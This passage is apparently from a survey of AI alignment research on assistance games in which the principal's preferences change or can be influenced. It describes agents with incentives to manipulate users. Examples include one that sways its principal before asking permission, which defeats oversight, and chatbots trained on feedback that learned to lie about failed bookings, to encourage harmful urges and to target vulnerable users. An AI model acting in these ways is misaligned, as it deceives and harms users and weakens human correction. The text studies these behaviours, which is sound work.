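| Dey and colleagues | Yes, for most users | Recognising that a belief may be out of date |
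| *HorizonBench* | Yes, after some life events | Inferring an unstated new preference |

The first two tests involve only limited kinds of correction. The Minecraft assistant treats a broken block as evidence about the plan. The note-keeping agent hears a complaint only after it has finished acting, and its software then writes the complaint into its notes. Nobody in either experiment told the assistant to stop partway through a task it was confident about, or tried to switch it off. The results therefore don't show whether an assistant that updates its notes well would also obey an order to stop.

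When PPO was failing in the Minecraft experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, which made it slightly more helpful. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could place the blocks instead. The private bonus in the off-switch game creates the same problem, since an agent with its own reason to act no longer benefits from a veto.

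A joint test of corrigibility and preference tracking could build on the household tasks. After the agent had learned that a user liked herbal tea, the user would switch to preferring coffee without notice and interrupt the agent while it was making the tea. Researchers would record whether the agent stopped, whether it let the user change its notes, and what it made the next day. An agent might stop but make herbal tea again the next morning, which would make it corrigible in this respect but bad at tracking. It might also finish the tea and then switch to coffee the next morning, tracking the change without being corrigible in this respect.

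Even that test would leave out the assistant's influence on its user's preferences. In all of these experiments, the simulated users changed according to profiles or plans that didn't depend on how the assistant treated them, much like the preset preferences in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' regret bounds. For example, an assistant that kept serving herbal tea could annoy its user but couldn't lead them to start liking it.

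## When the agent can change what the person wants

An agent can please a coffee drinker by making good coffee. If its behaviour also affects their tastes, it can instead get them to like whatever is easiest to make. The games in earlier sections mostly rule this out, because θ either stays fixed or changes on its own. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent influence θ, and shows that rewarding an agent for pleasing people can give it a reason to change what they want.

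### Putting influence into the model

Their model is the dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP. Like an ordinary MDP, it has a set of states and a set of actions. It also has:

- a set Θ of preference parameters, each with its own reward function R_θ;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state s′ and the next preference parameter θ′ together, from the current state, the current θ and the agent's action a.

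The standard assistance game is the special case in which θ′ always equals θ. If θ′ can differ from θ but nothing the agent does affects it, the person's preferences only drift. Preference influence requires θ′ to depend on what the agent does.

Carroll and colleagues use θ for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including beliefs and moods. They do this because current methods of learning rewards from behaviour can't reliably separate beliefs and moods from preferences. Learning a fact, such as that coffee causes headaches, may therefore count as a change in θ. The paper also assumes that the reward functions and the way they change are known, so the problems it finds don't come from uncertainty about the person.

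To say that an agent influenced someone, you have to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the agent with one that always does nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over sequences of θ that would result from doing nothing. A policy influences the person's preferences if it leads to a different distribution. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that maximizes it influences the person's preferences. If even one such policy leaves the natural reward evolution unchanged, there is no incentive, because the agent can maximize the objective without influencing the person.

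This definition is deliberately broad. It includes side effects that don't increase the agent's reward, so an agent rewarded only for behaving randomly would count if it happened to change people's tastes. It also includes influence that people welcome, such as a tutor's. Its weak point is the comparison with doing nothing, which is hard to define for some systems, such as a news feed that always has to show something.

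### The conspiracy example

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his natural preferences at the next step, whatever he believed before. Bob scores the system's actions as follows:

| Bob's preferences when the system acts | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
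|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Altered | 100 | −100 |

(The values for doing nothing come from a second example, which the paper calls mathematically identical. In that one, an app nudges a tired person to exercise.)

Suppose the system maximizes *real-time reward*, which scores each action by the preferences Bob has when the system takes it:

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because Bob still has his natural preferences. Every later one earns 100:

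| Number of steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over two steps, influencing Bob yields a total reward of 0, while doing nothing yields 20. From the third step on, influence yields more than doing nothing, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would have objected to this at the start, but after the change he approves of everything the system does.

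Assistance games usually discount later rewards instead of stopping after a set number of steps, but this makes little difference here. On the first step, influencing the person earns 110 less than doing nothing, and on each later step it earns 90 more. With discount factor γ, influence has the higher discounted total when 90γ/(1 − γ) is more than 110, or γ is above 0.55. Designers often choose values above 0.9.

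### When long plans favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that a similar result holds more generally. Their theorem covers DR-MDPs with finitely many states, no randomness and only two values of θ. The agent can change the person's θ by taking a certain action in a state it can reach, and the change is permanent. The condition is

r̄(after influence, judged by the new θ) − r̄(best without influence, judged by the old θ) > ε,

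where r̄ is the average reward per step over an unlimited future and ε is a positive margin. If some policy meets this condition, maximizing real-time reward creates an incentive for influence whenever the horizon (the number of steps the agent plans for) is long enough.

This happens because the system loses only a limited amount by changing someone, while the benefit keeps growing. If the loss were 1,000 and the benefit only 1 per step, the total benefit would still exceed the loss after a little more than 1,000 steps. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the same arithmetic applies.

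The condition depends on which version of the person is easier to satisfy, and a small difference is enough. A real person could come to have many different preferences, and it would be a coincidence if their present ones were the easiest to satisfy. However, the condition also assumes that a reward of 100 to the altered Bob can be compared with a reward of 10 to the natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons.

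### Why a short horizon is no cure

If long plans make influence worthwhile, limiting the agent to planning one step ahead is only a partial remedy. The agent would never start showing Bob conspiracy theories, because doing nothing earns 10 and showing him one earns −100. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him that way, because carrying on earns 100 and stopping earns −100.

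Carroll and colleagues identify three ways in which a longer horizon affects influence:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take several steps.
- It gives the agent more time to recover the cost of influence.
- It brings the long-term costs of influence into the calculation.

One of their constructed examples shows all three. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. The alternative earns −10 on each of the first two steps, by the end of which it has changed the person's preferences, and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. The totals are:

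| Horizon | Influence | Doing nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Doing nothing |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Doing nothing |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Doing nothing |

With a horizon of 1, the agent can't change the person's preferences. With a horizon of 2 to 5 it can, but doing so isn't worthwhile. Changing them is worthwhile with a horizon of 6 to 15. From 16 onwards, the falling rewards make it a bad choice again.

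With clickbait, a short horizon *causes* the problem. In Carroll and colleagues' version, a misleading headline gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting user gives ordinary news a reward of 2 and clickbait a reward of 3. The day after clickbait, the user ignores everything, giving a reward of 0, and the day after that trusts the system again. A recommender that plans only for today picks clickbait whenever the user trusts it, and averages 1.5 a day. One that looks two days ahead and makes a new plan each morning always picks news, and averages 2.

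According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But the same change could let a recommender find strategies that need more time, such as getting users addicted. Designers can't assume there is a safe length in between, because different kinds of influence become worthwhile at different horizons. Carroll and colleagues construct an admittedly contrived case where influence is the best choice exactly when the horizon is odd.

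### An assistance game with a changeable θ

A simple way to extend the assistance game to changing preferences is to let θ change along with the rest of the hidden state in the POMDP that solves the standard game. The reward at each step then depends on θ at that step. Carroll and colleagues point out that this amounts to choosing real-time reward, with the same incentives it gave Bob's system. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' online game also scores each round by that round's preference, and their positive results had to exclude preferences that react to past play.

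A variant of the cooking game Overcooked shows how an assistant might use this freedom. A person and a robot make soup, which takes three onions and one plate. Each soup is worth 25 points, and the person also enjoys some jobs more than others. Someone who enjoys only carrying onions gets 3 extra points per soup, while someone who enjoys only delivering plates gets 1. Doing a job makes the person like it more. Each onion they carry moves their preference halfway towards enjoying only that job.

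Suppose the person starts out enjoying only plates. The robot can block their way to the plates until they give up and carry onions instead. After three onions, their preference has shifted 87.5% of the way to onions, and they now get more enjoyment out of every soup. Carroll and colleagues say a robot maximizing real-time reward would have an incentive to do this, but they didn't train one to see whether it would.

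The robot in the kitchen at least gets in the person's way. An agent could have the same incentive and never disobey or obstruct anyone. Take the off-switch game, and suppose an action is worth −10 to the principal, as both players know. If the agent proposes it now, the principal will veto it and both will get 0. But the agent could first spend a week praising the idea. This wastes some of the principal's time, at a cost of 1, and has a 50% chance of changing their preferences so that the action is worth +10. Then the agent asks:

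| | Principal has changed (50%) | Principal has not changed (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's answer | Approves | Vetoes | – |
| Reward by preferences at the time | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Reward by original preferences | −11 | −1 | −6 |

(The numbers are only for illustration.)

The agent gains 4 on average by influencing the principal before asking permission. It still asks, accepts a veto and leaves the off switch alone. Its behaviour fits the theorem about deferring to a rational principal, which doesn't cover what the agent does to the principal beforehand.

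Yet the agent defeats the purpose of corrigibility. People want a veto over an agent's plans so that their own judgement can stop a bad one, but this agent changes that judgement first. It may not be corrigible at all by Soares and colleagues' definition, which requires that an agent not try to manipulate its programmers. But it would get a perfect score on a test that only checked whether it followed instructions.

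The remedies for the earlier failures don't help either, because this agent isn't overconfident, has no private goal, and already models the principal accurately. Knowing the principal better would only help it predict which kind of praise will influence them.

### Influence on simulated users

Researchers have tested whether systems act on these incentives, mostly with simulated people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on users whose preferences moved towards whatever they expected to see more of. The researchers represented each user's preferences as an angle, which started near 130° for everyone. Users whose preferences were near 80° or 270° chose less randomly than others, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users' preferences towards those angles.

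One recommender considered only the user's next choice, while another used reinforcement learning to plan over a longer period. A third also planned ahead, but its objective gave equal weight to engagement and to two checks on influence. The checks scored the user's choices by their initial preferences and by the preferences they would have developed with a random recommender, which stood in for doing nothing. Average totals were:

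| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with checks on influence | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but what users chose had no value by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender also shifted people's preferences, though less. The third recommender did best on the two checks, partly because its training objective included them, but it got about 30% less engagement than the other recommender that planned ahead and slightly less than the short-sighted one.

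A company couldn't read its users' true preferences like this, so Carroll and colleagues also tried estimating them with a model trained on past choices. The estimates ranked the two planning recommenders correctly but were too favourable to the one without checks, giving it a score of 1.28 by initial preferences instead of −0.08. The researchers say they designed the simulation so that a planning recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. The simulation therefore shows that such manipulation can happen, but not how often it would with real users.

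*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) is closer to an assistance game. It studies robots that physically help a person whose θ (for example, the tray where they want to put an object) can change. The robot's objective is to get the task done with as little assistance as possible, and doesn't include teaching or persuasion. But because the robot plans with a model of how the person learns, its plan can end up including changes to the person's goal. Here too, the preference changes are simulated. The paper adds that the person could be seen as keeping one fixed goal and changing only their subgoals, but that a robot often won't represent this distinction.

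### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for similar behaviour in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and repeatedly trained it to produce more of the replies that users liked and fewer of those they disliked. Other language models played the users. There were four settings:

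| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to put the user off the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
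| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot mostly exploits what the user already wants to hear rather than changing what the user wants. The advice setting comes closer to preference influence, because users start out undecided and the chatbot changes what they do. The booking setting does too, where a chatbot that can't book a flight to New York asks whether the user really wants to go in this weather. If the user decides to stay home, the request the chatbot couldn't satisfy goes away.

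The training also taught the chatbot whom to target. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their urges, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) could no longer distinguish it from the original model.

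Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to spot.

All this happened in conversations of only one or two exchanges, which is more evidence that a short horizon doesn't solve the problem. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the behaviour didn't get significantly worse. They found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

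They acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in general, but reply that the 2% result requires only a small minority of users to behave this way. That makes the experiment more relevant to real products, but it doesn't show how large this minority is or how easily a chatbot could identify it.

### What studies have measured in people

People's general preferences about AI seem fairly stable. In 2023, participants in a study described in their own words how an AI system should behave. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 of them their answers about 22 months later, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. However, seeing an old answer may encourage people to stand by it. When invited to edit their answers, participants changed an average of 57 characters.

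More specific preferences can change faster. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a human or an AI. In two experiments, they then assigned each person a partner at random, so many didn't get the one they had chosen. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The final sample had 529 people who talked to an AI for five minutes and 415 who talked to a human.

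People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had asked for a human. Because people were assigned to the AI at random, this result doesn't just reflect the kind of person who seeks out a chatbot.

The same researchers worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people, who talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

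*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned participants to different chatbots, without telling them which kind they had, and questioned them every week. The effect in the title developed over time, so a test of a single conversation could miss it.

The five-minute experiments and the month-long study measured influence on real people, but neither trained an AI to make people prefer it, so they don't show that an AI would have an incentive to do so. Some of the measured change may also be learning. Someone who expected a chatbot to be useless and found it helpful has learned something, even though a DR-MDP might record this as a new θ. To separate learning from a change in what people want, researchers could tell people beforehand how others had rated the AI's support, and see whether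 talking to it still changed their preferences.

The incentive could come from how companies train their products. If a company rewarded a chatbot for how often people came back to talk about their problems, a shift like the one in the 28-day study would raise the chatbot's reward. Training could then strengthen whatever caused the shift, even if nobody at the company meant to draw people away from their friends.

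## Which of a person's successive preferences should count

An agent with no reason to change its principal's preferences still has to decide what to do when they change. Carroll and colleagues begin with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget all that and order her fast food.

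An obedient assistant would order the food, but then it could never help Alice hold out against her later self, as she first asked. Economists call an arrangement that provides this kind of help a commitment device. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI system, unlike a person, can credibly commit to such a plan, as long as the user cannot switch it off. That condition conflicts with corrigibility. An assistant that let Alice delete the rule would be easier to correct, but the rule would hold only as long as she chose not to delete it.

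In a second version of the story, the assistant's designers trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. It learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

### When no policy suits every version of a person

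Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is an example, because no policy can satisfy both his natural and his altered preferences. With his natural preferences, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. With his altered preferences, he wants it always to show them, even if he were to recover.

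A change of preference doesn't have to cause ambiguity. Suppose a person switches from coffee to tea, and both before and after the switch they think the assistant should make whichever drink they prefer that morning. The same policy then suits them at both times, provided the model's state includes their current taste.

Making θ part of the state doesn't remove the ambiguity. The reward for a step then comes from a single, fixed function, R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′), which depends on the person's preferences before and after the step, but somebody still has to choose the function's values. When the system shows Bob his first conspiracy theory, θ is natural and θ′ is altered. The step is worth −100 according to θ and 100 according to θ′, and the notation doesn't determine which number to use. Using θ amounts to choosing real-time reward.

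Carroll and colleagues also prove that designers can turn any rule for scoring a whole history into an ordinary fixed reward by storing the history in the state and giving the entire score as reward at the end. A fixed reward function can therefore express any answer to the question of which preferences should count, so adopting one does not settle the question.

### Eight possible answers

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, R(t; θ) is the reward for step t under preferences θ. The person starts with preferences θ₀, has θₜ at step t, and ends with θ_H. The last two columns show what an agent pursuing each objective would do over a long period with Bob, who starts with his natural preferences, and with Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate a poet's life. Where several policies tie, the table shows the one Carroll and colleagues consider worst.

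| Objective | What the agent maximizes | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(t; θₜ) | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Σ R(t; θ_H) | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Initial | Σ R(t; θ₀) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural-shift | Σ R(t; θ), averaged over the θ he would have had at step t if the agent had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
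| Constrained | Σ R(t; θₜ), but only with policies that leave the natural course of his preferences unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | R(t; θₜ) for the present step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged | Σ R(t; θ*), where θ* is whichever preferences the designers consider correct | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; the policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by every θ | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

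The argument for real-time reward is that the present self is the one who lives through the moment. Bob's case counts against it, and so does a stranger case in which every version of the person prefers the agent to do nothing. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 5 to a person as they are now and influencing them is worth 0. After the influence, doing nothing is worth 25 and influencing them is worth 20. Over three steps, doing nothing throughout earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

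A defender could reply that the changed person is better off, but would have to assume that 25 points to the changed person are worth more than 5 to the original. This is the same kind of disputed comparison as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues think the agent should respect the judgement that both versions of the person share.

Final reward relies on hindsight, on the grounds that people's judgement usually improves with time. But it gives the agent even more reason to influence them, because the original self's objections no longer count. With real-time reward, converting Bob became worthwhile only from the third step. With final reward, a single step is enough, because the altered Bob rates the conspiracy theory at 100, while the natural Bob would have rated doing nothing at 10. Standard RLHF is partly similar, since people judge a chatbot's reply after reading it. A reply can therefore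 get a good rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

### The poet and the problem of lock-in

If everything is judged by the preferences the person started with, the agent gains nothing from winning the approval of a later self, but it could still have a reason to change the person. Carroll and colleagues show this with the story of Derek, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

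Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. The best policy by his initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep him one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and rates each further step as a poet at −10. This change in what he wants is a side effect of fulfilling his ambition, since he can't become a poet without losing the desire to be one.

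Another of their examples works the same way. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but now thinks that is too little and worries about it. This outcome scores 0 under his initial preferences, up from −1, but −5 under his new ones.

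Acting on a person's initial preferences can also cause *lock-in*, where the agent keeps the person as they were when it learned what they wanted. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the agent will keep him that way, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. Retraining the agent on his current preferences may not help, because by then he will ask it to continue.

In the cooking game, real-time reward gave the robot a reason to push the person towards onions, but initial reward can give it a reason to keep them away. Suppose the person at first enjoys handling only plates, and passes some onions on the way back across the kitchen. Putting one in the pot would help the team, but it would also lead the person to enjoy handling onions. The robot therefore has an incentive to block the person from the onions.

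### Safer objectives that do less

Natural-shift reward is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences the person would have developed without the agent. It still fails for Derek because he would go on dreaming of poetry if left alone, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones. It also doesn't reward an agent for helping people develop in ways they wouldn't have managed alone.

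The constrained objective maximizes real-time reward using only policies that leave the natural course of the person's preferences unchanged. This keeps Bob and Derek safe, but it also rules out influence that people welcome, such as a good teacher's. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.

The myopic objective has the weaknesses of short horizons, such as favoring clickbait. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a video site always recommends whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest total viewing session. It doesn't plan ahead, but its prediction already covers what happens later in the session. If the company keeps retraining the predictor on new data, the process amounts to a standard method for finding the best long-term policy. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, the system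 would end up behaving as if it had planned the whole session.

Privileged reward works if the designers can identify the right preferences, but it doesn't help them do so. One suggestion is to use what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking calmly, but nobody is ever in that condition, so the designers have no one to ask. Even with the right θ*, Derek's problem can recur, because fulfilling a person's wish may change that person.

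Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, has two requirements. The first, *unambiguous desirability*, is that the policy must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. The second, Pareto efficiency, is that among the policies that meet the first requirement, the agent must choose one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

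The proposal works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook and the teacher Taylor might become each prefer their own career, but both agree that staying stuck would be worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. The proposal's main advantage over real-time reward is that the assistant never has to compare a cook's satisfaction with a teacher's. Its weakness is that a single dissenting version of the person can block everything the assistant might do, as in Bob's case, where only doing nothing is allowed.

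For Alice, the result depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means that the assistant places no order, ordering fast food fails the test, because the Alice who made the rule would object. If it means that the assistant doesn't exist, Alice might order the food herself. Stopping her would then be worse than the baseline by her later preferences, so the assistant would have to let her have the food.

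There may be no formula that gets every case right. The tired person whose app can nudge her to exercise has the same numbers as Bob, so an objective that uses only the numbers has to treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the app to nudge her and the recommender to leave Bob alone. Critics can reply that the numbers must have left something out, such as whether the influence involves deception. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could ever include everything that matters. They point out that people manage to help friends whose wishes change without an agreed theory, and hope AI systems could learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

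### What the philosophy of changing selves implies for Alice

Carroll and colleagues credit the philosopher Parfit with some of the earliest work on what changing preferences mean for rational choice. In their summary, he considered whether a person could evaluate their whole life without favouring any moment in it, and concluded that this was impossible in practice because people always evaluate at a particular time.

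Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses a present-aim theory, on which people should act on the aims they have now. When Alice asks for fast food, this means ordering it. Her earlier resolution is a past desire, so it counts only if she still has it. The main objection is that, on this theory, it doesn't matter how she came to have her present aims. If the assistant had soothed away her concern for her health, her new aims would count just as much.

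On the rival self-interest theory, people should do what is best for them in the long run, even when it conflicts with what they want now. That seems to favour refusing, but Carroll and colleagues object that "best in the long run" isn't specific enough to give an agent an objective. Health is a plausible standard, but the contented Alice of the second story would reject it.

L. A. Paul, known for her work on transformative experience, argues that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self, because such a decision alters the preferences a person would use to judge it. Ordering one burger hardly changes a person, so this argument gives the assistant no reason to treat a single order as special. But if the assistant ran a long campaign to make Alice stop caring about her health, Paul's view seems to imply that it couldn't justify the campaign by calculating how satisfied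 she would be. It couldn't justify the opposite campaign that way either, and an assistant that talks to Alice every day will probably influence her somehow.

Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a more practical test, under which a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment afterwards. The soothing assistant passes this test. Richard Pettigrew objects that the test can mislead when the nudge has manipulated the person's preferences, and he suggests requiring the person's approval both before and after the nudge. The soothing assistant fails this stricter test because the first Alice would have been horrified. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's condition from single nudges to whole policies.

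For people's own decisions, Pettigrew proposes giving each self a weight and maximizing the weighted average of their utilities. Suppose the two Alices rate the options as follows (the numbers are only for illustration):

| | Refuse | Order the food |
|---|---|---|
| Alice when she made the rule | 10 | −10 |
| Alice when she asks for fast food | −4 | 6 |

If the earlier Alice has weight w and the later one 1 − w, refusing is worth 14w − 4 and ordering is worth 6 − 16w, so the assistant should refuse if w is more than one third.

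This at least makes the disagreement precise. Carroll and colleagues consider the framework a significant step forward, though Paul was not convinced. But someone has to choose the weights, and reasonable choices can produce inconsistent plans. Suppose Alice always gives her current self a weight of 0.7. When she makes the rule, the earlier Alice is her current self, so the earlier Alice's weight, w, is 0.7 and the assistant should plan to refuse her later request. When she asks for the food, w has fallen to 0.3, so the assistant should order it. She could have predicted this change when she made the rule.

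Carroll and colleagues add that weights and utilities may be hard to separate. If the later Alice's rating of 6 already includes some regret about breaking her resolution, the weighted average counts the earlier Alice's wishes twice.

All of these calculations, like the eight objectives, also add up rewards over time. Some philosophers reject this too, arguing that the story of a life matters in its own right. On their view, recovering from an illness could be better than declining into one, even if the two lives had the same numbers of good and bad days.

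### Treating each self as a separate principal

Weighing the preferences a person holds at different times resembles weighing the preferences of different people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people and tries to maximize some combination of their rewards, such as the sum. Each person cares only about their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative, and people may gain by misrepresenting what they want.

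If the assistant averages a person's earlier and later requests, the person has an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the earlier Alice asked for no fast food, and the later Alice would like it twice a week. If the later Alice expects the assistant to average the two requests, she should ask for fast food four times a week so that the average is two.

Fickinger and colleagues found much the same in a small simulated grid, where a robot watched two people and inferred a single reward function from their combined routes. When the two people had similar wishes, the second did best by taking the route they preferred. When the first person wanted something quite different, the second did better by departing from that route to pull the robot's estimate back towards their own wishes.

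Better design can't always remove this incentive. Fickinger and colleagues apply Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting. Suppose people care much more about what the robot will do later than about the demonstrations they give it. Suppose also that the robot's method involves no randomness, and that each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Then either the robot chooses between only two courses of action, or one person decides what it does.

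For successive selves, letting one person decide corresponds to initial or privileged reward, which gives one self full authority. The exception for two options also applies to Alice if the assistant can only refuse or order the food. The assistant could refuse unless both Alices wanted the food, and neither would gain by lying. With a third option, such as a smaller portion, there would be no guarantee that neither Alice could gain by lying.

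People's demonstrations are more honest when misleading the robot would reduce their own reward. In another of Fickinger and colleagues' games, people take turns choosing for the robot and get the reward from each choice immediately. The robot then makes one choice, picking the option that the most people seem to favour. Suppose a person's favourite option is worth 1 and the next best is worth 0.5. To pretend to prefer something else, they must choose it at least half the time, which loses them at least 0.25T in reward over T turns. They can gain at most 1 from the robot's choice, so pretending isn't worthwhile with more than four turns. It could be worthwhile again if the robot made as many choices as the people had.

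This suggests that an assistant should take weeks of healthy eating more seriously than a single request. But it also exposes a problem with Alice's rule. The earlier Alice gives up nothing by telling the assistant to refuse all future requests, because the later Alice goes without.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot serving several people can keep losing reward indefinitely, because even honest choices don't show how strongly people prefer their favourites. A robot serving one perfectly rational person would only need to learn that person's favourite.

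The analogy between selves and people is limited because separate people can respond to one another, but the earlier Alice can't reply to the later one. Carroll and colleagues imagine what would happen if Bob's selves could reply to each other. The natural Bob might inflate his objection to outweigh his altered self's future approval, the altered Bob would inflate his approval in return, and neither would have a reason to stop. In reality, the last self to speak has the advantage of knowing what the others said.

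A bigger difference is that an agent can create the selves it serves by changing a person's preferences. A recommender that converts Bob does something similar to adding a fourth person who agrees with it, which a robot working for three people can't do. Fair voting rules usually assume the voters already exist, so they offer little protection against this. Successive selves also share a body and usually care about each other to some degree, which may make their conflicts easier to settle than those between strangers.

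### Governing the change instead of choosing a self

Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that designers should regulate how an AI system affects the development of a person's preferences, because some influence is unavoidable. They criticize ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. Their alternative is to maximize an estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

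- *Inner coherence.* The system should limit conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which run from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values.
- *Reflective endorsement.* Looking back at the end of the period, the person should have little wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence.* The person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
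- *Epistemic integrity.* The system should not add to factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Under the first constraint, refusing Alice's request for fast food might help restore coherence if the request is a passing want that conflicts with her long-term commitment to her health. But if she has reconsidered what matters to her, the assistant would be holding her to a commitment she no longer has. The two cases can look identical when she places the order, so the assistant would still have to find out which one applies.

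The soothing assistant is harder to rule out. It passes reflective endorsement because the final Alice is satisfied, and final reward has the same weakness here. If the assistant never says anything false and just talks about the pleasures of eating, it may pass epistemic integrity as well. Bounded influence could stop it, but only with a tight limit, which would also stop an assistant that gradually taught Alice to enjoy vegetables.

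The formula for bounded influence also has a gap, because it measures only the distance between the person's *average* preferences under the system and under the baseline. Suppose concern for health runs from −1 (none) to 1 (obsessive), and Alice would stay at 0 without the assistant. A policy with an even chance of moving her to −1 or 1 leaves the average at 0, so the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence compares the full probability distributions instead of the averages, so this policy would count as a change. Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch and could fix this without abandoning the idea.

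Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that staying close to what would have happened anyway is a poor aim if the person is addicted or their preferences reflect discrimination. They also leave open how to measure most of the quantities involved, where to set the limits, and which changes count as improvements.

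The approach doesn't completely avoid choosing whose judgement counts, either. The system tries to maximize well-being, which includes both the satisfaction of people's preferences and objective aspects of a good life. Someone has to decide how much each contributes, and the designers of a privileged reward face much the same decision. The constraints make a bad choice less dangerous, because a system that has misjudged what is good for Alice must still limit how far it changes her. Kanwal and Tran suggest that these requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so an app that places a takeaway order once a month would need much less supervision than a companion that talks to Alice every day.

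## Corrigibility that does not depend on uncertainty about the goal

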